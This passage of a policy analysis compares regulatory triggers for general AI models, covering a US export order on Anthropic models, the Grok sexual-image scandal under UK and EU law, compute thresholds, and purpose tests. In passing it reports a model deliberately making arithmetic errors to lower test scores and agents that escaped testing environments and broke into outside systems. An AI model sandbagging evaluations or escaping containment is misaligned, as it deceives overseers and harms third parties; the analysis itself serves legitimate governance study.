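Mayer Brown interprets the episode more narrowly, saying BIS was responding to the models' offensive cyber abilities and not claiming authority over AI models in general. On that view, the trigger was a capability. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and BIS did not publicly describe the ability or say at what level it becomes too dangerous.

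Because the order named the products, it needed neither a capability score nor a compute threshold. A score low enough to cover Fable 5 might have covered its rivals too, and a compute threshold could have missed it. Anthropic also didn't have to measure anything to know that the order applied. The order was easy to undo as well. Lutnick lifted the restriction in 18 days, whereas the export entry for model weights remained in the regulations, mostly unenforced, for 22 months.

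A model's name is in theory the easiest regulatory trigger to evade, because a developer can retrain the model slightly and give it a new number. But BIS could have sent another letter covering the new version the same afternoon. The bigger weakness is that officials could impose and lift the restrictions without publishing any standard that the models had failed or met.

Other developers therefore learned little about their own position. The four House members asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide. A published rule would have answered most of those questions in advance. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could have written one quickly by describing the models' technical parameters under its temporary classification for items it has not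 yet permanently listed.

The secrecy also made unequal treatment hard to rule out. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

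Court rulings on the Pentagon's label conflict, and they do not settle the motive for the export order, which came from a different department. In August a federal judge in California called the label unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

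### GPT-5.6 and the end of the lawsuit

OpenAI's experience is some evidence that officials were not only punishing Anthropic. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on the day Commerce partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. It had shown the government the model and its plans beforehand, and shared the names of the partners who would get access. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one.

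OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after customers had begun to depend on the model. Anthropic is responsible for much of that difference if it had first refused a request, as Sacks says, but not if officials had approved the launch, as Anthropic says.

One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The legal-technology company had employees in Canada and had built its platform around Fable 5. It dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and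 without process". As in *Bernstein*, the government relaxed its restriction before an appeals court could make a binding ruling, and here no judge ruled on the order. Whether remote access is an export is still unsettled.

The power therefore remained after the order was withdrawn. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignored the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew about them. Because is-informed letters are private, outsiders cannot be sure whether any other developer has received one.

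That testimony is probably the best support for the Center for American Progress's view that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Lutnick's second letter also records Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, which sounds much like a licence condition. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's analysis, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects that an ordinary licensing law would come with disclosure and court review.

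Conner returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which lists unknowns including which models the government's unpublished framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had already gone to court for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

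## What happens to each trigger when one model can produce any kind of output?

The Commerce Department named two models, which let it avoid defining what made a model dangerous. A rule for a whole industry needs such a definition, and the people who write control lists normally base it on an item's function. A valve controls the flow of a fluid, so officials can judge whether that function matters to a nuclear programme and list the valves that perform it. A general AI model has no single function. The same weights correct essays, retouch holiday photos and write exploits, depending on the user's request.

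### Two tests for connecting a tool to a harm

A law can connect a tool to a forbidden product in two ways. A "made for" test covers tools designed or altered to make the product. A "could produce" test covers any tool able to make it, whatever the designer intended. For narrow tools, the two tests usually give the same result. An app for undressing people in photographs meets both, and a spreadsheet meets neither.

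For general models, the "made for" and "could produce" tests give opposite results. Suppose a list has 50 entries, each for a different harmful output, and 20 general models can produce all 50. A "made for" test matches none of the models to any entry, because no developer built its model for any one of those outputs, while a "could produce" test matches all 20 models to every entry. Neither result helps an official decide which models need attention. Under the second test, 49 of the entries are also redundant because every entry covers the same 20 models. A single entry for "highly capable models" would cover them too, and officials would again have to choose a threshold for general capability.

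Export law has some wording that is too narrow for general models and some that is too broad. Entry 4D004, which controls hacking tools, probably doesn't cover a general model that writes exploits. The "capable of" wording in the missile controls, if applied to AI, would cover that model even when a school uses a copy to mark essays.

A compromise rule that covers only tools people mainly use for harm could miss a general service that produces more harmful output than those tools do. If a general service makes 100 million images a day and 0.1 percent are abusive, it produces 100,000 abusive images a day. A dedicated app that makes 10,000 images a day, all of them abusive, produces a tenth as many, yet the rule would cover only the app.

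British ministers were already planning to ban software that makes sexual images when a general model began producing such images in bulk.

### The Grok episode

xAI built its chatbot Grok as a general-purpose assistant, and Elon Musk's social network X then embedded a version in its platform, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it sexualise the picture with a few words of instruction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that users generated and spread on X at 23,000 or more.

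The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites researchers who estimated that users were making up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. It links the surge to a "spicy mode" that xAI had added to its image and video generators. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, which looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days around the new year. In 53 percent of the images, people wore "minimal attire". The sample covers only public posts on X, so it can't show what share of Grok's total output these images made up. Many people were presumably using Grok for other things, which makes the episode a good test of the law.

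### Two British offences and a power in reserve

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, created two offences for suppliers of image tools, and the wording of the two differs in an important way.

The more serious offence concerns child sexual abuse images. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images or for "facilitating" their creation. Possessing or supplying a thing made or adapted for this purpose is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. Suppliers have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the thing was. As of July 2026, the government had not set a date for the offence to take effect.

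This is a "made for" test with an extension for later changes. It covers a person who retrains an ordinary image model to produce abuse images, since that person has adapted it. It probably does not cover the company that trained the original. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of proceedings in the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones complained that the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models". He supported an amendment, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), that would have made providers of other generative AI services assess whether people could use them to produce abuse images, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The government had offered only to allow such assessments.

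The second offence covers tools for making fake intimate images and has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, nobody may make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think that the supplier was supplying it for that use. A company therefore can't avoid liability by not disclosing its intentions. It has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

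The ministers responsible wrote that the offence would capture "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more", even when the people in the images had consented (Hanson and Levitt, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The list includes AI models but does not make clear whether general-purpose models count. In a case like Grok's, a prosecutor could point to the spicy mode, the volume of images and a supplier that carried on after the first reports. The defence would reply that a reasonable person considering all the circumstances would also take into account the millions of people who use the chatbot for homework and news. The case would be stronger against the image generator, because of its spicy mode, than against the chatbot as a whole. The offence came too late to cover the images of early 2026.

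On 14 April the government told the Commons that, in addition to the tool offence, it was taking a power to extend the Online Safety Act, the main British law on internet platforms, to AI chatbots. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, general-purpose chatbots "such as Grok" would then have to remove illegal intimate images proactively. The government would have had less need for this power if the tool offence had clearly covered those chatbots.

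In March the Lords had voted to go much further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. This comes close to a pure "could produce" test. In June, the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described this as a proposal, with no immediate risk for developers.

Another British law applies regardless of what a tool is for. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of another adult without their consent, or to request one. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government brought this offence into force in response to the Grok controversy. The offence is an output trigger that applies to the user and does not require the company to do anything.

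### The European ban

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, prohibits a provider from putting such a system on the market if generating the material is its intended purpose. It also prohibits this if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

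Grok would probably pass a "made for" test. A second test starts with what a system could produce, then exempts systems with good enough safeguards. Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed that test. The outcome was foreseeable after the first reports, and the thousands of images produced each hour showed that it was reproducible. Users needed only a short prompt, and according to Taylor Wessing, Grok's image tool appeared to lack the safeguards that OpenAI and Google had built into theirs.

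An earlier version of the ban might have missed Grok, which is a general-purpose model. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* described the political agreement as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" was to undress people or show them in sexual scenes. If that summary is accurate, the negotiators closed this gap in the final text.

For users, the ban depends only on purpose. A business that uses a badly protected system to design advertisements does not break the ban, even if the system accidentally produces a prohibited image. The preamble also confirms that providers may keep developing the underlying ability to generate images. They break the rule only if they supply a system without adequate safeguards.

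| Rule | What brings a tool or person under it | Does it cover a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse image generators | Somebody made or adapted the tool for that use | Probably only after somebody adapts it |
| UK, intimate image generators | A reasonable person would say the supplier offers it for that use | Arguably, if the supplier promotes or tolerates the use |
| UK, creating or requesting images | A person makes or requests an image without consent | Covers the user, not the model |
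| EU, first case | Intended purpose | No |
| EU, second case | Foreseeable outcome and inadequate safeguards | Yes |

Enforcing the ban on AI nudification tools may prove harder than drafting it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). But in the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

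### One model and five moves

Suppose a company plans to train a general model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It faces an artifact rule that requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations, a capability rule that covers any model scoring at least 50 percent on a hacking test, and an output rule that bans supplying controlled technical information or forged intimate images. The company wants to avoid all three rules while selling much the same product, and it has five options.

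| Move | Artifact trigger | Capability trigger | Output trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under a number | Fails (Nvidia's A800 chip) | Weak (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's deliberate arithmetic errors) | Holds, since there is no number |
| Split or rename the model | Fails unless the parts count together (linked computers in the 1990s) | Holds if testers examine the assembled product | Holds for the content, but the duty may miss a service (standalone Grok) |
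| Offer a service, not a file | Fails for weights (BIS's cloud opinions), holds for chips in the data centre (November 2026 rule) | Holds if the rule covers services (the British definition of a "thing") | Mostly holds, since the company can check answers |
| Publish the weights | Fails in export law (published exclusion) | Holds only until release (retrained open models) | Holds against users, not the developer |
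| Divide the output into permitted parts | Holds, since outputs are irrelevant | Holds if the test covers the whole task (trials with novices) | Fails for information (*The Progressive*), mostly holds for images |

The company could stay under the compute limit by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 operations, then recover most of the lost ability through distillation or longer reasoning. The hacking score is also easier to lower for a general model, because its maker would lose few customers by removing the skill or hiding it from testers. The maker of a dedicated hacking tool would have nothing left to sell if it weakened the tool's one skill.

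The company could instead build three specialised models with 4 × 10^25 operations each, and a small program that sends each request to the right one. Customers would see a single product, but it would fall below the artifact rule's limit unless the rule's wording added the three models' operations together. Testing each model's capabilities separately could also miss what the models can do together.

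Something similar happened with Grok, apparently without any new engineering. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X has to assess the risks of its services every year. None of its three reports so far mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who found that Grok comes in three variants, argues that the reports should have covered it because it is either part of X or a related system.

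In Britain the split limited what the regulator could investigate. Ofcom (2026), which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a case against X in January over images that people made and shared there, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Act generally covers a chatbot only if users can share content with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography, in which case the main duty is to check users' ages. The same family of models could therefore make the same illegal picture on two services, and Ofcom could investigate only one of them. The new power over chatbots should let ministers close this gap.

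Keeping the model on its own servers helps protect the company from a rule on exporting weights, because remote users never receive them. It helps less with the newer image laws, because the British Act counts a service as a "thing" and the EU covers both putting a system on the market and putting it into service. Drafters who start with a harmful product in mind apparently find it easier to cover services than export officials do, because export law developed around shipments. An output rule is also more practical for a service than for a model distributed as a file, because the company has a record of every request and can block the answer.

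A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Under the EU ban, a provider has to respond to reports that people are getting round its safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases as an example. This concession is realistic, but it may leave open-weight developers with little to do after release. Much will depend on the phrase "significant technical modification". If a hobbyist can strip out the safeguards with an afternoon of extra training, a court may have to decide whether that modification was significant. In Britain, a hobbyist who did this to make abuse images would have adapted the model, but the original developer would have a good argument that it had not done so.

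In the fifth move, a user divides a forbidden answer into questions that are each acceptable, then combines the answers. Export law is very vulnerable to this because it classifies information piece by piece, as in BIS's 400 MHz example. A company can look for suspicious combinations in one customer's history, but it can't see the questions that customer asks a competitor. A narrow model limits this tactic because it can answer only some of the questions, while a general model can answer nearly all of them and help combine the answers.

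Rules on intimate images are less vulnerable, since assembling the parts still produces a forged picture, and the law applies to the picture however it was made. British lawmakers also covered tools for "facilitating" an image's creation, so the offence may include a tool that supplies only one stage. Read broadly, though, that word would include any photo editor, and the only limit is the requirement that somebody made or supplied the tool for that use.

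### How governments change the category

Legislators, like companies, can change which side of a legal line a model falls on. The amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not ban nudification tools. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament proposed its own version, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban applied from 2 December with no exemption for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. A general image model without adequate safeguards could therefore come under the ban that day without any change to its weights.

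A year is quick for European legislation, and the scale of the abuse was a good reason to hurry. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the prohibitions are meant to address real harms but objects that lawmakers rushed them instead of using the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

Indonesia and Malaysia needed no new category to respond to the images. They blocked access to Grok, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Like the Commerce Department's order in June, the blocks targeted a named product and cut off every harmless use of it.

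Such changes are harder to predict for a general model. A valve manufacturer can read the control list and see which uses worry officials, and a new entry for cameras will not affect its products. A general model can already do most of what any future entry might describe. Its developer has to follow politics in every field where the model can be used, because a scandal over images, chemistry or election advertising could bring the model under a new rule.

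Governments can drop a category just as fast, as Commerce did with the export entry for model weights. The new British power over chatbots creates some of the same uncertainty. Ministers can use it to bring general chatbots under the illegal-content rules without another Act of Parliament, which will be useful if the technology changes again. But until they do, developers know only that chatbots are "set to be brought into scope" (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026).

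### Do safeguards make a general model narrow?

A developer could object that this problem is only theoretical, because customers use a product with trained refusals, filters and usage limits rather than raw weights. If those safeguards work, a model capable of making an intimate forgery will not make one for them. On this view, regulators should classify the product in the form customers use, much as BIS leaves a router outside the main encryption entry until someone activates its encryption.

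The Grok episode partly supports the objection. Rival image generators were also general, and Taylor Wessing's comparison suggests that the difference was their safeguards. The EU has largely accepted the argument for this one kind of output, since its second case does not cover a general system with adequate protection. The preamble lists possible methods, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. The protections must match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

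At this scale, it is hard to say how much reduction is enough. If a filter had stopped 99 percent of the images at the reported peak of 6,700 an hour, 67 an hour would have got through, or about 1,600 a day at that rate. That would have been a huge improvement, but the remaining images would still have harmed many people.

Safeguards are also much easier to change than a router's hardware lock. A company can weaken a filter overnight to please customers, or remove it for some of them, without retraining the model. X said in January that it had introduced measures against the images. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters still found Grok generating sexualised pictures of people, even when the user said the person had not consented. Vergnolle argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's protections, or never built them,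 for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

Each safeguard also restricts only one kind of output. A filter for intimate images does not block exploits or missile designs, so the developer needs a separate filter for every entry on the list. Controlled technical information is much harder to filter than nudity.

Checking safeguards can be illegal, because a tester who gets a model to produce child abuse images commits a crime. A minister told MPs that the British government had therefore introduced a legal defence for selected experts (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). The EU's preamble allows for such testing where national law permits it. Without these exceptions, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's claim that its safeguards work.

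They also depend on people. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three employees for most of 2025, a year when the chatbot reached 83.5 million monthly users by one estimate. Nobody could learn the size of that team from the model's weights or test scores. Ofcom is still gathering evidence on whether X met its duties over illegal content, and by mid-October, nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

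## Do combined, purpose-based or company-based triggers hold better?

The EU's ban on nudification tools can cover a general model because it combines two tests, one for what the system foreseeably produces and one for how well the provider guards against it. Lawmakers have also combined triggers in other ways, and some have based them on the company that builds the model or the purpose somebody has for it, rather than on the model itself.

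A hard case for all these designs is a ten-person company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further to write exploits and sells access to the result. Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^25 operations and the small company adds 10^21. One Nvidia H100, running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could do the extra training in about 700 hours, which would cost roughly $2,000 at $3 an hour.

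### A presumption the developer can contest

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is formally a capability trigger, with training compute used as evidence. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

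The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that they will. Developers allocate computing power well before a big training run, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so they can often give notice before the model exists.

A developer that disagrees with the classification can send its arguments with the notice. It must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. These arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the class. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense, since it has the training logs and test results.

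The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

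This design addresses several weaknesses of a threshold based on compute alone. The Commission could designate a capable model trained with relatively little compute, such as DeepSeek-V3, which a compute threshold would have missed. A developer with a large but harmless model can seek an exemption, which the American export entry for model weights never allowed. Officials must also follow a published procedure and keep a public list of the models in the class, so quietly reclassifying a model would be harder for them than for the NSA under its secret benchmark.

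However, the presumption fits the definition less well over time, because the threshold is fixed while "the most advanced models" keep improving. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have matched the best in the world in 2023 and be well behind them now. Its developer would then have a good argument for leaving the class, as would dozens of others, and the Commission would have to answer each one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

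### Companies that modify a model

The Commission did not want every business that adapts a model to take on a developer's duties, so its guidelines apply them only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. A company above the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

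For the ten-person company, a third of the original compute is 10^25 operations, and it used one ten-thousandth of that. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and this company does not come close to qualifying. Designation doesn't obviously help either, because it classifies a model and puts the duties on the model's provider, who under the guidelines is still the original developer.

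If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a product for the European market as the provider. A sentence in a licence could therefore move the duties from a large laboratory to a small company that has never seen the training logs.

The one-third rule is a defensible way to decide who should write the documentation, since a company that changes a model only slightly has little to document. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or make it better at one harmful task.

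### How the EU has applied the rules

The Commission can correct a bad threshold by updating it or by designating models individually, but both take staff and political attention. In February 2026 it moved the criteria for designation down its list of priorities, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Two months later it had not committed to a new compute figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to set one. In late July the Act's text still had the 2024 figure.

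Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions, so the classification already affects what a company has to answer.

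The first serious dispute is about another part of the trigger, whether a model has been put on the market. Over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the rules do not apply to a model that its developer has not yet put on the market, even if it exceeds the compute threshold, matches the best models in the world and breaks into a company.

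Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Without that ability, a developer could avoid the presumption by miscounting, and the Commission might not know there was a model to designate.

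### A definition that moves with the frontier

A legislature could avoid having to update a numerical threshold by defining the covered models relative to the best ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI this way. To count as frontier AI, a general-purpose model or system must do at least as well on a wide set of capability benchmarks as the best one did a year earlier.

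Suppose the best system scored 150 on such a set a year ago and the best today scores 180. Every system that scores at least 150 is currently covered. In a year, the minimum will rise to 180 without any amendment to the law, whether or not a new system has beaten that score. A model that scores 160 will then no longer be covered, even if its weights haven't changed.

The minimum on any date is the best score from a year earlier, so a developer that plans to release a model in six months already knows what the minimum will be. But it does not know how its own model will score, so the definition suits audits of finished systems better than security rules for the training run. The definition also needs an agreed set of benchmarks and a decision on whether unreleased models count towards the record. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition compares a model only with those that companies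 have widely deployed for at least a year.

The number of systems covered depends on the pace of progress, and that pace has little to do with how dangerous the systems are. If the record rose only from 178 to 180 in a year, the rule would cover only the few systems at 178 or above. After a year of rapid progress, it would cover far more. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that a model trained on specialised data can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They concede that fixed proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer.

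The ten-person company would be covered if it built on a recent open-weight model, because the definition includes systems regardless of who made them. This is an advantage over the EU's rule for modifiers. But the general ability of the downloaded model would trigger the coverage, so a firm that had tuned the same model to summarise contracts would be covered too. Brundage and colleagues worry that small start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching products. If the company had built on an older model, it would not be covered, however good its product was at writing exploits.

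The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal testing body develop a dynamic definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. Such a definition would exclude the contract summariser more reliably, but it would also bring back the difficulties of testing for a single skill.

### Regulating the company

Facts about a developer, such as the tiny size of Grok's safety team, are the best argument for making the company the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

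Besides the usual complaints about compute, they object to model-based triggers because training compute is hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide, for example, whether to count a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier copy, or the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, lawmakers also have to decide when training ends. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another. Capability triggers have a different problem. If a company takes on duties when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one.

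Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithmic secret, or hire a saboteur. Two of its models might be harmless separately but dangerous together. A rule that covers the whole company can deal with all of these risks, and officials don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Such a rule might require the developer to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, whichever models they appear in. It would also cover the developer before it releases a model, when it is now unclear whether the EU's rules apply.

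The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham split would be conspicuous. Their argument is fairly convincing, but they may underestimate the accounting problem. Their sample wording counts only spending on models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company that spends $1.5 billion on AI could attribute $600 million of it to advertising or recommendation systems and stay under the limit. Auditors could challenge the split, but they would again have to argue about what the models are for.

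California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a model trigger with a company trigger. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when it releases such a model. Only the large ones must publish and follow a detailed safety framework. By August 2026 three states had enacted laws requiring safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

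The revenue test spares universities and start-ups, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the test by splitting up. But a developer that misses either condition avoids the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year or so without selling a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would not count as large in California, although a spending test would probably cover it.

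Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Claude's training compute points to another gap. SB 53 covers the company, but its main duties still apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a large frontier developer can release a leading model that those duties don't cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that would close this gap by regulating all of a developer's risky activities once it trains a single model above the threshold. California can also change its definitions, though the Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

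Neither approach would do much to regulate the ten-person company. Its spending is about a billion dollars below the threshold, and the base model in the example is too small to count under SB 53. If the original developer had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the law might treat the small company as a frontier developer, because the total includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. But the wording leaves unclear whether another developer's training run counts, and even if it does, the company would have only the lighter duties.

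Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, company-based rules will still be necessary but may not be enough, and that "we do not have any very good answer". They think restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Graylin and Rosenwasser would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory body, under a government supervisor. Such a body might respond faster than a legislature, but a firm that only fine-tunes models would presumably not be a member.

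### The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals that pose a similar problem of general use. Industry needs many toxic chemicals in enormous quantities, and chemists can always make new ones. Article II therefore treats every toxic chemical and its precursors as a chemical weapon, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

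The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine which chemicals governments have to declare and open to routine inspection, but they do not limit the ban.

| Chemical | Schedule | Ordinary use | Banned if somebody intends it as a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1 | Almost none | Yes |
| Thiodiglycol | 2 | Inks and dyes | Yes |
| Phosgene | 3 | Plastics | Yes |
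| Chlorine | None | Water treatment | Yes |

This makes the ban very hard to evade by changing the product. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. No schedule listed Novichok agents at the time, but the ban still applied because the agent was toxic and its purpose was to kill. Member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year, which extended declarations and inspections to them. Companies that screen DNA orders, by contrast, have to keep updating their lists to catch new variants.

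The criterion also differs from the "specially designed" test in export law, which depends on the maker's intention, whereas the Convention looks to the holder's. A cylinder of chlorine is lawful in a waterworks but becomes a weapon when a soldier prepares to drop it on a town. A test like this can apply to a general product without banning it, which neither the "made for" nor the "could produce" test can do for a general AI model. Export catch-alls work similarly when they cover any item, listed or not, that an exporter knows is going to a weapons programme.

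The drawback of a purpose-based trigger is that someone has to prove what a person intended. In April 2018, chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria, and the Syrian government denied responsibility. In January 2023, investigators for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Convention, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders. That conclusion came almost five years after the attack, even though bodies and empty cylinders had been left behind as evidence.

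Governments can also reclassify a use by assigning it a different purpose. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 100 hostages. Because law enforcement is a permitted purpose, states argued for years about whether such chemicals were allowed. In 2021 most of the members that voted decided that spraying them was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

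American prosecutors have stretched the criterion the other way. They used the law that implements the Convention to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime, though the crime fitted the law's wording well enough.

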